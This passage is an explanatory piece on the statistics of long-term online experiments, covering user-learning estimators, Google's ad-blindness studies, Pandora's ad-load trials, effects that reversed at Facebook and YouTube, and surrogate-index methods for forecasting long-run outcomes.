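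δₜ = (Tₜ − T₁) − (Cₜ − C₁).

The difference-in-differences estimate is the change in the treatment group minus the change in the control group. Suppose that a website rearranges its menus, and people with the new menus view an average of 9.0 pages in the first week and 9.9 in the fourth. In the control group, the average rises from 10.0 to 10.3, perhaps because of the season. The estimate is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 pages. The new menus reduced page views by 1.0 per person in the first week and by 0.4 in the fourth, so most of the disadvantage has gone.

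The estimator relies on the following model, in which the average outcome in period t is

a + bₜ for the control group, and

a + bₜ + τ + δₜ for the treatment group.

Here, bₜ covers everything that changes over time in both groups, τ is the immediate effect of the treatment, and δₜ is the learned effect, which is zero in the first period. The change in the treatment group is bₜ − b₁ + δₜ and the change in the control group is bₜ − b₁, so subtracting the second from the first leaves δₜ.

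The method depends on τ staying constant. If a notification works better during an election, the method counts the extra effect as learning. Sadeghi and colleagues say that seasonal differences large enough to cause serious bias are rare, and that a company that suspects one can repeat the test at another time. The method also needs either the same users in every period or a sensible way to handle absences. For clicks or purchases, the company can count an absent user as zero. For a metric such as satisfaction, it has to assume that the same kinds of people are missing from both groups.

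In the Mail button experiment, the daily confidence intervals overlapped too much to tell from a graph whether the effect was really fading. Splitting the data into two periods and applying the formula gave clear evidence of a decline (p = 0.0083).

A significant result from the estimator does not necessarily mean that users learned. In another example, a Microsoft application showed the treatment group a special page about new features the first time they opened it after an update, while the control group saw the regular page. Each group had about 300,000 users. The treatment group viewed the regular page 5.1% less over the first three days, but by the end of the third week the loss was only 1.2% and no longer significant. The estimator detected significant "user learning" in the first week. However, both groups saw the regular page every time they opened the application after the first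 launch, so the loss could have shrunk without anyone learning anything.

### How Google measured ad blindness

In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied whether Google users who see more ads, or worse ones, learn to ignore them, which they call ads blindness. They also studied the opposite, ads sightedness, in which good ads make people more willing to click.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* reports that following an A/B test for several months did not work for measuring user learning. The learned effect was often much smaller than the immediate effect of showing different ads, and the immediate effect varied with the season and with other updates to the system. Even small variations could hide the learning. The researchers found it basically impossible to correct for this with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment.

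The following invented figures show what they were trying to separate. Each figure is the number of ad clicks per 1,000 searches, depending on what people are used to and what they see today.

| | Sees the usual ads today | Sees more ads today |
|---|---|---|
| Used to the usual ads | 100 | 110 |
| Used to more ads | 88 | 97 |

Suppose showing more ads raises clicks from 100 to 110 on the first day. After three months of this, people have become less willing to click, and the number falls to 97. The total effect is −3 clicks, made up of an immediate gain of 10 and a loss of 13 from user learning. An ordinary A/B test compares 97 with 100 and cannot show how much of the difference comes from learning.

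Google's first solution was a post-period. After months of treatment, Google shows both groups the usual ads and subtracts the control group's clicks from those of the former treatment group. In the example, this gives 88 − 100 = −12. Both groups now see the same ads, so the difference must come from what they saw before. Google uses this carryover, which Bing tried to eliminate, as its measurement. Google also compares the groups before the treatment starts to check that they are alike.

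Experimenters can't use a post-period to measure learning until the treatment is over. They also have to measure it promptly, because people may start to unlearn as soon as the usual ads return.

The cookie-cookie-day design measures learning while the treatment is still running. A permanent group of cookies sees more ads every day. Each day, Google also draws a new random group from a large pool of cookies that otherwise sees the usual ads, and shows this group more ads for that day only. The one-day group has therefore had almost no chance to get used to the change. Google subtracts the one-day group's clicks from the permanent group's, which gives 97 − 110 = −13 in the example. Both groups see the same kind of ads on the same day, so the season and other updates affect them alike.

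The two designs produce slightly different estimates in clicks, but both correspond to people becoming about 12% less likely to click. The estimates would differ more if people had learned something that mattered in only one version, such as where to find a button that the other version lacks.

Keeping people in fixed groups does not by itself isolate the effect of learning. For its *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025), Google removed news results for 1% of users in eight European countries and kept the groups the same up to day 78. This gave users time to learn, but comparing them with ordinary users still measures the learned and immediate effects together.

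Separate groups with different lengths of exposure also require many users. Sadeghi and colleagues analyse a version in which the company divides n users into k equal groups and adds them to the treatment one after another. If σ² is the variance between users, the estimate of the learned effect has a variance of 2kσ²/n. With the difference-in-differences estimator, the variance is 8(1 − ρ)σ²/n, where ρ is the correlation between the same person's behaviour in two periods. If ρ is 0.5 and k is 14, difference-in-differences has one-seventh of the variance.

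Sadeghi and colleagues simulated a 14-day experiment with an effect that decayed at a rate of one-third a day. Difference-in-differences gave an average estimate of 0.339 for this rate, with a standard error of 0.052. The design with many groups gave 0.581 with a standard error of 2.107, too imprecise to be of much use in such a short test. But the simulated effect changed only because of learning, as difference-in-differences assumes. The extra groups are worth adding when a company suspects that the immediate effect is changing as well.

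### From a learning curve to fewer ads

Google followed ten changes to the number of ads or the way it ranked them. People's willingness to click moved quickly at first and then more slowly towards a new level. Hohnhold and colleagues found that they could describe these paths reasonably well with exponential curves that shared the same learning rate. If L is the eventual learned effect and r is the learning rate, such a curve has the form

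U(t) = L × (1 − e^(−rt)).

Each day, users cover the same fraction of the remaining distance. If r were 0.02 a day, they would be halfway after 35 days.

A shared learning rate lets a company estimate the eventual effect before people have finished learning. Suppose willingness to click has fallen by 5% after 30 days. With a rate of 0.02, people have completed 45% of the learning, so the eventual loss is 5%/0.45, or about 11%. The confidence interval grows by the same factor. If the true rate were 0.01, the eventual loss would be about 19%. The company therefore needs a good estimate of the rate from longer experiments with similar changes.

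Google also wanted to predict learning without running a long experiment for every change. It found that ads blindness depended on the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked on, measured by the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they linked to. People who repeatedly click on useless ads have good reason to stop clicking. Ad quality also helps explain why the number of ads matters. The blog post *Focus on the Long-term* (glinden, 2022) points out that a company that shows more ads has to go further down its list of available ones, which lowers their average quality.

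A long experiment usually lasted about three months and provided only one data point for the prediction model. With so few data points, a complicated model can fit past experiments very well and still predict new ones badly. Testing the model on experiments left out of the fitting does not fully solve this problem, because a left-out experiment may be nearly identical to one used in the fitting. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore recommend using simple, interpretable models and keeping similar experiments together, so that they are either all used for fitting or all left out for testing.

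Their models could predict how users would respond to a fairly wide range of changes to Google's ads, but responses to changes in the page's appearance were much harder to predict. A short-term measure of ad quality was a useful guide to user learning when the change was to ad quality.

The results gave Google an OEC for its ads that includes expected user learning. In 2011, Google changed the auction that decides which ads appear, giving more weight to whether people are satisfied after clicking. Learning was especially strong on smartphones, and Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. A short test of fewer ads would mainly have shown the lost clicks.

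Hohnhold and colleagues argue that the apparent learning is unlikely to be due to a fault in the experiments, because there is no obvious reason why a problem with long-lived cookies would depend so predictably on the quality of ads. They also found that stronger treatments had stronger effects, as one would expect if people were learning. These are good reasons to believe that ads blindness is real. But experiments that randomise users cannot show how advertisers respond, for example by bidding more when there are fewer places for their ads.

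### Why a longer test is no simple cure

The lost cookies and departing users that Dmitriev and colleagues warn about can hide the learning that a company is trying to find. Companies therefore can't conclude from Google's experiments that running their tests for longer is enough.

Suppose that Google shows more ads to a small share of users, with the click rates from the table above. After three months, 60% of the people in the treatment group still have their original cookies. The other 40% have recently deleted theirs and entered the group with new ones, after seeing the usual ads elsewhere. The treatment group then averages

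0.6 × 97 + 0.4 × 110 = 102.2 clicks,

compared with 100 in the control group. The experiment shows a gain of 2.2 clicks, although making the change permanent would cause a loss of 3. The immediate effect is still there at full strength, because people with new cookies see more ads right away. Only the learned effect has become smaller.

The company can restrict the analysis to cookies that were present from the start of the test, as Sadeghi and colleagues suggest. However, people who keep their cookies for months may differ from those who delete them. Analytics Toolkit's *What does "Cookie Churn" mean?* explains that those who keep them become less representative of all users as the test gets longer. Assigning accounts instead of cookies helps, but only for people who sign in.

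Users who leave because of the treatment can reverse a result too. Suppose each group starts with 500 people who visit five times a week and 500 who visit once. The treatment makes 100 of the occasional visitors leave and has no effect on anyone else. The remaining 900 people make 2,900 visits a week, or 3.22 each, compared with 3.00 in the control group, so the treatment seems to have raised visits per person by 7%. If the company divides by all 1,000 people it assigned to the treatment, the average is 2.90, a 3% drop.

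However, the company cannot always tell who has left, because someone who deletes their cookies also appears to have left. If this happens equally often in both groups, it makes real differences harder to detect but does not create false ones.

The groups can also influence each other, even outside social networks. Someone might have a phone in the treatment group and a laptop in the control group. If they learn to ignore ads on the phone, they may ignore them on the laptop too, which lowers clicks in the control group and makes the learned effect look smaller. Longer experiments leave more time for this to happen.

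Meanwhile, the rest of the product keeps changing. A menu that helped people in January may be unnecessary by July because the company has improved its search. Competitors release new products, and events such as the COVID-19 pandemic can change what people need. Even a perfectly run six-month experiment measures the effect of a change only under the conditions of those six months, so the company still has to judge whether those conditions will continue.

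## Long experiments in which effects grew, faded or reversed

Despite these problems, some companies have run experiments long enough to compare an early effect with a later one. One of the most detailed was at Pandora, an internet radio service that people can use for free if they listen to ads. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a 21-month experiment, from June 2014 to April 2016, in which Pandora varied the number of audio ads among almost 35 million listeners.

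### Pandora's audio ads

Pandora normally interrupted the music four times an hour, alternating between one ad and two. Nine treatment groups, each with 1% of listeners, got three, four or six interruptions an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per interruption. A control group of 10% kept the normal schedule, and everyone stayed in the same group throughout. Pandora could not always fill every ad slot, and it changed the schedule only in its mobile apps, which accounted for about 80% of listening. The group scheduled for the most ads therefore heard an average of 5.0 an hour, and the group scheduled for the fewest heard 2.7, instead of the planned twelve and three.

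In the final month, the group with the most ads listened for 2.9% fewer hours than the control group, and the group with the fewest ads listened for 1.8% more. Each extra ad per hour reduced listening by about 2.1%.

Goli and colleagues express the effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in listening for a 1% increase in ads. For hours of listening, it went from about −0.02 to −0.07. The effect grew for a year and mostly settled only after 12 to 15 months, so a test of a month or two could have underestimated it by a factor of three. Pandora phased in the new schedules over the first six weeks, but that cannot explain why the effect kept growing long afterward.

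Listeners probably needed time to notice the extra ads, since one or two more an hour is less obvious than a price rise. Radio listening is also partly a habit. Only about 18% of the lost hours came from people listening less on the days they used Pandora. Another 42% came from active listeners using it on fewer days, and 40% from people who did not use it at all that month. Someone who plays music on the drive to work will probably listen for the whole drive, but may choose something else the next morning.

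Even a threefold change in the elasticity may not affect the decision if a company cares only about the total number of ads heard. If Pandora played 10% more ads an hour, that total would rise by 9.8% with the early elasticity and by 9.2% with the later one. The difference matters more if the company also wants to keep people listening for other reasons, such as to sell them subscriptions. At Pandora, though, more ads led more people to pay $4.99 a month for the version without ads.

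How long an effect takes to stabilise also depends on the metric. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* (2024) describes a second Pandora experiment, which changed the number of ads for more than seven million users over 18 months. As in the first experiment, the effect on listening took more than a year to stabilise, but the effect on subscriptions took less than six months.

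### What Pandora's ordinary data would have shown

Goli and colleagues also tested whether Pandora could have estimated the long-run effect without the experiment. They tried to do so using only the 18 million listeners in the control group, who heard different numbers of ads for ordinary commercial reasons.

| Method | Change in hours per extra ad | Change in days of use per extra ad |
|---|---|---|
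| Experiment | −2.1% | −1.9% |
| Comparing listeners who happened to hear more or fewer ads | −3.5% | −1.1% |
| The same, adjusted for age, location and earlier listening | −6.3% | −4.2% |
| Using differences in advertisers' demand between regions and age groups | −11.5% | −8.9% |

Most of these methods greatly overstated the effect, and the more sophisticated ones did worse. Following the same listeners over 20 months also overstated it, giving a loss of 6.6% of hours per extra ad. The experiment found a loss of 2.3% among people who were listening before it began.

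One likely reason is that Pandora limits how often a person hears the same ad. People who listen all day use up the ads available to them and then hear fewer per hour. Heavy listening therefore reduces the number of ads per hour, but in the data it looks as though fewer ads make people listen more.

For paid subscriptions, the observational methods even got the sign wrong, implying that more ads would lead fewer people to subscribe when the experiment showed an increase. These analyses used listening from the same final month as the experiment, so they failed because the ads weren't randomly assigned, not because the data covered too short a period. A company that relied on them would probably show too few ads, whereas relying on a one-month experiment might lead it to show too many.

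### Growth at other companies, and fading at Pinterest

Effects grew much less when LinkedIn changed the minimum gap between ads in its newsfeed. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) compared members who always had a given gap with members who had it only occasionally, a method similar to the one Google used to study ad blindness. After three months, the learned effect on clicks and revenue was far smaller than the immediate effect.

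People can scroll past an ad in a newsfeed but have to sit through one on the radio, which may explain part of the difference between the LinkedIn and Pandora results. Three months may also have been too short, since most of the learned effects at LinkedIn had not yet settled. Daily visitors adapted quickly. Less active members changed more slowly, and their later behaviour differed more from their first reaction.

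The number of people who use a service each day can be especially slow to respond. Sigerson and colleagues report that when a social media company changes how it ranks content, the effect on daily active users can have a half-life of about a month, meaning it takes that long to reach half its long-run size. If the effect follows an exponential curve, as ad blindness did at Google, 15% of the long-run effect appears within a week, 28% within two weeks and 88% within three months. To forecast the long-run effect from the effect at the end of the first week, the company would have to multiply its estimate by 6.7, which would also multiply the random error by 6.7.

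Benefits can grow slowly too. YouTube tested more varied recommendations on its home page for more than four months, and more people watched at least one video a day. Sigerson and colleagues cite the company's finding that this gain grew over time.

Facebook gave some users a feed sorted mostly by time instead of by which posts they were likely to click, like or comment on. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that time spent was 3% lower after ten days and still falling when the experiment ended. A separate experiment in 2020 found an average loss of 20% over three months. The two feeds may have differed in other ways, so the gap between 3% and 20% does not reliably measure how much the loss grew over time.

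Pinterest, a service for saving and sharing images, spent more than a year testing a badge, a small marker on the app's icon that shows something new is waiting. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the badge raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but later by only 2.5%. Some people probably opened the app out of curiosity and then learned that the badge rarely led to anything important.

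A forecast based on the badge's early effect of 7% would have correctly predicted an increase in Pinterest's daily users but overestimated its size. Adjusting that forecast to match Pandora's experiment, where the effect roughly tripled, would have made the error larger. The forecast would have been 21%, more than eight times the later effect.

### When the early result pointed the wrong way

In a few experiments, the early result was a poor guide even to the direction of the long-run effect. Cunningham and colleagues give the examples of Facebook removing some of its quality filters and YouTube demoting sensational videos. Sigerson and colleagues add a Facebook test of fewer notifications and a Bing test of deliberately poor search results.

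| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes some quality filters | After a month, users see about 0.4% more posts and are more active by most measures | After two years, they are less active |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" or "tabloid-style" videos | After three weeks, watch time is down by 0.5% | After three months, it is higher than in the holdout |
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent falls | After a year, it is higher than in the control group |
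| Bing makes its results less relevant | People put more effort into refining their queries | They come back less often |

Facebook normally ranks posts lower if it classifies them as low quality. When it switched off some of these filters for a random group of users, removing the filters for clickbait and "ad farms" (websites that exist mainly to show ads) had the biggest impact. People responded to this material at first, but presumably came to find the feed less worth opening.

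The one-month result comes from an internal Facebook document and the two-year result from a 2023 book by Jeff Horwitz. Cunningham and colleagues do not give the size of the later loss, so it is hard to judge how much it mattered. Facebook probably changed its ranking system during those two years. If so, the experiment measured the effect of going without a changing set of filters, which may differ from the effect of permanently removing the original ones.

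The YouTube figures come from Cristos Goodrow, who worked on the site's recommendations and whom John Doerr quotes in a book on setting goals. They are consistent with a simple model in which a change has an immediate cost and people gradually learn to value the improvement. Suppose that demoting the videos immediately reduces watch time by 1.0%, and that viewers' growing trust in the recommendations eventually adds 1.3%. If trust has a half-life of 30 days, the percentage effect on day t is

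−1.0 + 1.3 × (1 − 2^(−t/30)).

The effect is −0.64% after two weeks and −0.50% after three, as at YouTube. It turns positive after about nine weeks and reaches +0.14% after three months. A company that stopped the test after two weeks would have rejected a change that had a positive effect by three months.

The company could not tell from a shrinking loss alone whether watch time would eventually recover fully. If trust eventually added only 0.8%, the early loss would also shrink, but watch time would never recover fully. After three weeks, the effect would be −0.69% instead of −0.50%, and both estimates would have random errors. To tell the two cases apart, the company would have to wait longer or have good evidence from similar changes.

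Reducing Facebook's notifications had the opposite pattern to the news app's evening reminder, with a loss first and a gain later. People spend less time on the app at first because they have fewer prompts to open it. But the remaining notifications are more often worth opening, so people may learn to trust them or be less inclined to switch them off. Facebook needed more than a year of data to see the gain.

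In this experiment, Bing deliberately created the kind of problem that the earlier ranking bug had caused by accident. The change had opposite effects on users' effort and loyalty, rather than an effect on one metric that reversed sign.

In the Facebook filter case, people clicked more on content that made the service worse. Many participants in the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper had found that quality and predicted engagement (the chance that someone clicks, likes or comments) were negatively correlated. An internal Facebook analysis from 2019 also found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to be low quality.

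Such correlations can be misleading if they come only from posts that people saw. Suppose a feed shows a post only if its engagement and quality scores add up to more than 10. A post with an engagement score of 3 needs a quality score above 7, while one with an engagement score of 9 needs only a quality score above 1. Among the posts shown, high engagement will tend to go with low quality even if the two are unrelated among all posts. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, but the participants thought there was often enough evidence of a real conflict.

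Most platforms accept some loss of engagement to show better content, and participants generally believed that this helps keep users in the long run. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because companies have other reasons to remove poor content, such as pressure from advertisers and regulators.

### Nine years without ads

Facebook has run another, much longer experiment since 2013, randomly assigning a small share of new accounts to a holdout that sees almost no ads. Most people in the holdout probably don't know they are in an experiment. Kellogg Insight's *Everyone Hates Ads on Social Media. Or Do They?* (2026) puts the size of the group at roughly 14.5 million people.

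In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) used the holdout to measure how much ads reduce Facebook's value to its users. In 2022, they surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries, about a quarter of them from the group without ads. They offered each person a random amount between $5 and $100 to stop using Facebook for a month. To encourage honest answers, they picked 2% of the answers at random and honoured the offer if the person had accepted it. They used the share of people who accepted each amount to estimate the median price.

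The median value people said they placed on Facebook was $31.95 without ads and $31.04 with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet people with ads had spent 9.4% less time on Facebook in the week before the survey. A company would therefore see a clear loss from ads if it measured time spent, but not if it measured stated value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that useful ads may make up for annoying ones, or that both effects are small.

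The survey's 95% confidence interval for the effect of ads on value runs from a loss of $3.06 to a gain of $1.25, so ads may still have reduced value for users. A 9.4% fall in value, matching the fall in time spent, would have been a loss of about $3.00, which is just inside the interval. The survey therefore rules out a loss much larger than this, but it is too imprecise to show whether value fell proportionally less than time spent.

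The survey covered only people who had used Facebook in the previous month, so it could have missed users who left because of the ads, which may also have biased the result. Long-standing users also showed no significant difference, but they too had chosen to stay. Four of the seven researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's parent company, and a fifth had worked there during the research.

The experiment shows that people's experience of a service can differ greatly for up to nine years without producing a large difference in how much they say the service is worth to them. It cannot show whether the effect on value grew or faded, because nobody measured value at the start.

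### How common are reversals?

Sigerson and colleagues report in an August 2026 workshop paper that most of the participating industry experts did not consider sign reversals a prevalent concern. The organisers had drafted a set of claims beforehand, and the group spent eight hours discussing and refining them. The participants can draw on many of their companies' unpublished experiments, but the finding is a shared judgement rather than a count of reversals.

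Participants identified three areas where reversals are more common:

- changes to the quality or relevance of content, such as the Facebook and YouTube examples;
- aggressive monetisation in games, which raises revenue at first but drives players away;
- some pricing experiments, such as those at the accommodation site Airbnb.

The pricing problem can arise because some guests book earlier than others. Suppose a host raises the price of a room for next summer. A two-week test in January might show only the lost early bookings, even if someone later takes the room at the higher price. Revenue would then fall during the test but rise by the end of the summer, without anyone changing their habits.

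Some published evidence suggests that reversals are rare. Microsoft found no significant ones in 2012, and Netflix found that decisions based on two weeks of data would usually be the same after two months. But neither result is much evidence about effects that take a year to appear, as happened at Pandora.

A company may have reversals even if it finds none in its long experiments. If it examined 100 of them and found no reversals, the true rate could still be about 3%, because a 3% rate would produce no cases in 100 experiments about 5% of the time. At a 3% rate, a company that runs 10,000 tests a year would have 300 reversals. Microsoft also counted a reversal only when the early effect and the opposite later effect were both statistically significant. If a company has an 80% chance of detecting an early gain and a 30% chance of detecting a smaller loss later, it will detect both in about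 24% of real reversals, assuming that the errors are independent.

Companies miss other reversals because of how they choose which tests to continue. They usually stop a test if the early result is bad, so they do not find out whether the effect would have improved. If the early result is good, they often release the change to everyone, which leaves no control group. Sigerson and colleagues note that companies tend to keep long-term holdouts for their most important changes, which may not be typical.

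Suppose a company tests 1,000 changes in a year. After two weeks, 100 look clearly harmful and the company stops them, although 20 of them would eventually have become beneficial. Another 100 look clearly good and the company releases them, although five will eventually do harm. If the company keeps holdouts for ten of the released changes, chosen at random, there is a 58% chance that they include none of those five. In that case, the company would have no record of any of the 25 potential reversals.

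Published cases are biased in the other direction. Participants in the workshop thought that the literature exaggerates how often effects reverse, because an experiment whose effect stays the same makes a dull article. The two workshop papers are also not independent evidence, since several people helped write both and the later one takes its Facebook filter and YouTube examples from the earlier one. The published evidence is therefore enough to show that reversals happen, but not to estimate how often.

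The workshop's judgement about where reversals occur may be more useful than its judgement that they are rare. Suppose the effect reverses in 100 of a company's 10,000 tests, and 60 of those are among its 500 tests of content quality, monetisation and pricing. The reversal rate is 1% overall, but 12% in those areas and about 0.4% elsewhere. A two-week test might therefore be enough for a change that speeds up a page, but not for one that shows people more clickbait.

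Testing changes one at a time can miss another kind of reversal. According to Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?*, the company has found features that had positive effects in individual tests but a negative effect together over months. For example, ten new buttons might each attract people when tested alone but make the app confusing when combined. The individual effects don't have to change over time, so running each test for longer would not reveal the problem, but comparing users who have all ten features with a holdout group that has none would.

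Most of this evidence also compares the same business metric at two dates, such as the number of daily users after two weeks and after two months. This comparison cannot reveal harm that keeps people coming back, as in the gambling example. Such harm is hard to detect even when a company looks for it. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes seldom affect satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to measure.

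## When a short-term metric can stand in for a long-term outcome

Medical researchers judged treatments by early measurements long before websites ran A/B tests. A trial that counts deaths can take years, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as the size of a tumour. In AIDS treatment, doctors can measure virus levels in the blood and CD4 immune cell counts well before they know whether a drug saves lives, according to *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023).

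### Prentice's criterion and the arrhythmia trial

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for deciding whether a surrogate is good enough. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the outcome should not depend on which treatment they received. If W is the treatment (1 for the drug, 0 for the control), S the surrogate and Y the outcome, the criterion is

Y ⊥ W | S,

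where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the vertical bar means "given".

Suppose a cancer drug prolongs life only by shrinking tumours. Patients whose tumours measure 2 cm after three months should then live equally long with or without the drug. If those on the drug die sooner, either the drug does harm in some other way or the two groups of patients with 2 cm tumours differ in something else that affects survival. A strong correlation between tumour size and survival is not enough to meet the criterion, because it only shows that patients with smaller tumours tend to live longer.

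The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported its first results the same year, showed how dangerous it can be to rely on such a correlation. Heart attack survivors are more likely to die suddenly if they have frequent irregular heartbeats, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress these beats, expecting to save lives. The researchers first checked whether a drug suppressed each patient's irregular beats. If it did, they randomly assigned the patient to keep taking it or to take a placebo.

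The trial's 1991 report covered two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated.

The surrogate had improved in all of these patients before the trial assigned them to a group, and counting their irregular beats more accurately would not have revealed the danger. The usual explanation is that the drugs can trigger fatal heart rhythms. A low count of irregular beats was a good sign in a patient who took no drug, but not when the drug had lowered the count.

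### The surrogate index

A product change can affect people in many ways, and a single metric is unlikely to reflect them all. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) therefore use several proxy metrics and user characteristics to predict the long-term outcome. They call this prediction a surrogate index.

The method needs two sets of data. In the experiment, the company knows each person's treatment W, surrogates S and characteristics X, but has to wait for the outcome Y. In the past data, it knows S, X and Y, but nobody needs to have received the treatment. The company uses the past data to estimate

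h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

the average outcome among people with surrogates s and characteristics x. It then calculates h for everyone in the experiment and subtracts the control group's average from the treatment group's.

If h is linear, this amounts to multiplying the effect on each surrogate by its weight in the prediction and adding up the results. Suppose the news app uses two surrogates, days of use in the first week and whether someone switches off notifications. In its past data, each extra day of use predicts 0.6 more days a week in the sixth month, and switching off notifications predicts 1.5 fewer. The evening notification raised use by 0.03 days and the share of people switching off notifications by 0.1 percentage points, or 0.001. The forecast is

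0.6 × 0.03 − 1.5 × 0.001 = 0.0165 days,

whereas the holdout showed a loss of 0.02.

The forecast would have been right, apart from random error, under three assumptions. To begin with, chance must decide who gets the treatment, at least among people with the same characteristics. If S(1) and Y(1) are a person's surrogates and outcome with the treatment, and S(0) and Y(0) are the same quantities without it, this means that in the experiment

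W ⊥ (S(0), S(1), Y(0), Y(1)) | X.

A properly run A/B test satisfies this by design.

Surrogacy is Prentice's criterion with user characteristics added:

Y ⊥ W | S, X.

Readers who have the same characteristics and used the app in the same way during the test must, on average, use it equally often in the sixth month, whether or not they get the evening notification. That is a strong assumption when the company has measured only two aspects of how they used the app.

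Comparability means that the surrogates predict the outcome in the same way in both sets of data. If P records which set a person belongs to,

Y ⊥ P | S, X.

This might fail if the past data come from an election year, when people who started reading more were unusually likely to continue. The past data must also include people like those in the experiment, or the company has to guess h for them.

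These assumptions are enough because the average outcome in the treatment group is an average over people with different surrogates and characteristics:

E[Y | W = 1] = E[ E(Y | S, X, W = 1) | W = 1 ].

Surrogacy lets the company drop W = 1 from the inner expectation, because the treatment gives no further information about the outcome once the company knows S and X. Comparability lets it replace that expectation with h(S, X) from the past data. The same steps work for the control group. Because assignment is random, the difference between the two averages is a treatment effect.

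Athey and colleagues prove that these two sets of data can never contradict the three assumptions taken together, because neither set contains both the treatment and the outcome. A prediction can therefore fit the past data perfectly and still give the wrong treatment effect.

They also derive how large the error is when surrogacy fails. Suppose the treatment has a direct effect c on everyone's outcome, meaning an effect that the surrogates do not reflect, and the other assumptions hold. Leaving out characteristics for simplicity, the index misses

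c × E[ρ(S)(1 − ρ(S))] / [ρ(1 − ρ)],

where ρ is the share of people in the experiment who get the treatment and ρ(S) is that share among people with surrogates S. The fraction multiplying c is near 0 if a person's surrogates almost reveal which group they are in, and near 1 if they reveal almost nothing. For most product changes it is close to 1, because their effects are tiny compared with the differences between users. The index then misses nearly all of the direct effect.

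Adding surrogates can reduce the direct effect. For example, an education programme may raise wages by improving mathematics, language and social skills. A researcher who measures only mathematics would miss the wage gains from the other two.

### Predicting nine years of employment from six quarters

Athey and colleagues tested the surrogate index on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. Researchers in Riverside randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, then followed their employment for 36 quarters. On average over those nine years, the programme raised the share of people in work by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

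Athey and colleagues then set aside the later results from Riverside and tried to predict them. Their past data came from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and they ignored who had been in the programme. Their surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first few quarters.

| Quarters of data | Average effect on employment so far | Nine-year effect according to the surrogate index |
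|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

Assuming that the effect in the first six quarters would last would have overestimated the nine-year effect by more than 80%, because the programme's advantage later shrank. The index corrected for this because early employment only partly predicted later employment in the other three places. For earnings, the index used six quarters of data to estimate a gain of $239 a quarter, close to the $249 found in the full experiment.

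The forecast succeeded partly because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which contributed about 2.0 of the 6.4 points. For the other 30 quarters, the index implies an average effect of 5.0 points, still close to the actual 5.3.

The six-quarter estimate has a standard error of 0.6, half that of the nine-year experiment. The index is more precise because it leaves out differences in people's later careers that their first six quarters do not predict. But this precision can be misleading. With one quarter of data, the standard error is only 0.3, and the 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.7 points is far below the true effect.

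Athey and colleagues had the full nine years of results, so they could test assumptions that a company normally can't. With one quarter of surrogates, the employment rate over the nine years was still 5.2 percentage points higher for people in the programme than for similar people in the control group with the same surrogate values, so the surrogacy assumption clearly failed. With six quarters, the difference was 0.4 points and no longer statistically significant.

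Comparability failed even with six quarters. People in Riverside worked 1.1 points less than people elsewhere with the same surrogates and characteristics, a statistically significant difference. This may have caused little bias, because an error that is the same for everyone cancels out when the control group's average is subtracted from the treatment group's. The error would not have cancelled out if an early job had been less likely to lead to lasting work in Riverside than elsewhere.

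Without assuming both surrogacy and comparability, six quarters of data can't establish whether the effect is positive or negative. The effect could be anywhere from −18.6 to 12.4 points without surrogacy, and from −7.6 to 19.4 points without comparability. The choice of six quarters also relied partly on hindsight, since the nine-year results showed that one quarter was too few. Athey and colleagues therefore want researchers to build a library of surrogate indices that have worked in several studies, so that the next job-training programme can use one with a track record.

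### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a surrogate that is positively related to the outcome, yet worsens the outcome. Chen, Geng and Jia described the problem in 2007, and Tyler VanderWeele analysed its causes in 2013. Sign reversals like the one from Facebook's quality filters are a special case in which the surrogate is the short-term version of the long-term outcome. Such a surrogate is called an autosurrogate. The paradox can also occur without any change over time, because the surrogate and the outcome can be different things.

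One cause is an effect that bypasses the surrogate, as with the arrhythmia drugs. If a treatment raises the surrogate by a, each unit of the surrogate adds b to the outcome and the treatment has a direct effect of c, the total effect is

ab + c.

The outcome gets worse if c is negative and larger in size than ab, so when ab is small, even a small side effect can change the sign of the overall effect. For the evening notification, the gain through the two surrogates was 0.0165 days, so a direct loss of 0.0365 days from months of interruptions would explain the overall loss of 0.02 days.

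The paradox can also arise when the surrogate and the outcome share a cause. People interested in a product are more likely both to click on an advertisement for it and to buy it. Athey and colleagues point out that clicks may therefore predict purchases well in data from informative advertisements. A clickbait advertisement gets more clicks without making anyone more interested in the product, so the prediction fails. They suggest adding time spent on the seller's website as a second surrogate, which should reduce the error but may not remove it.

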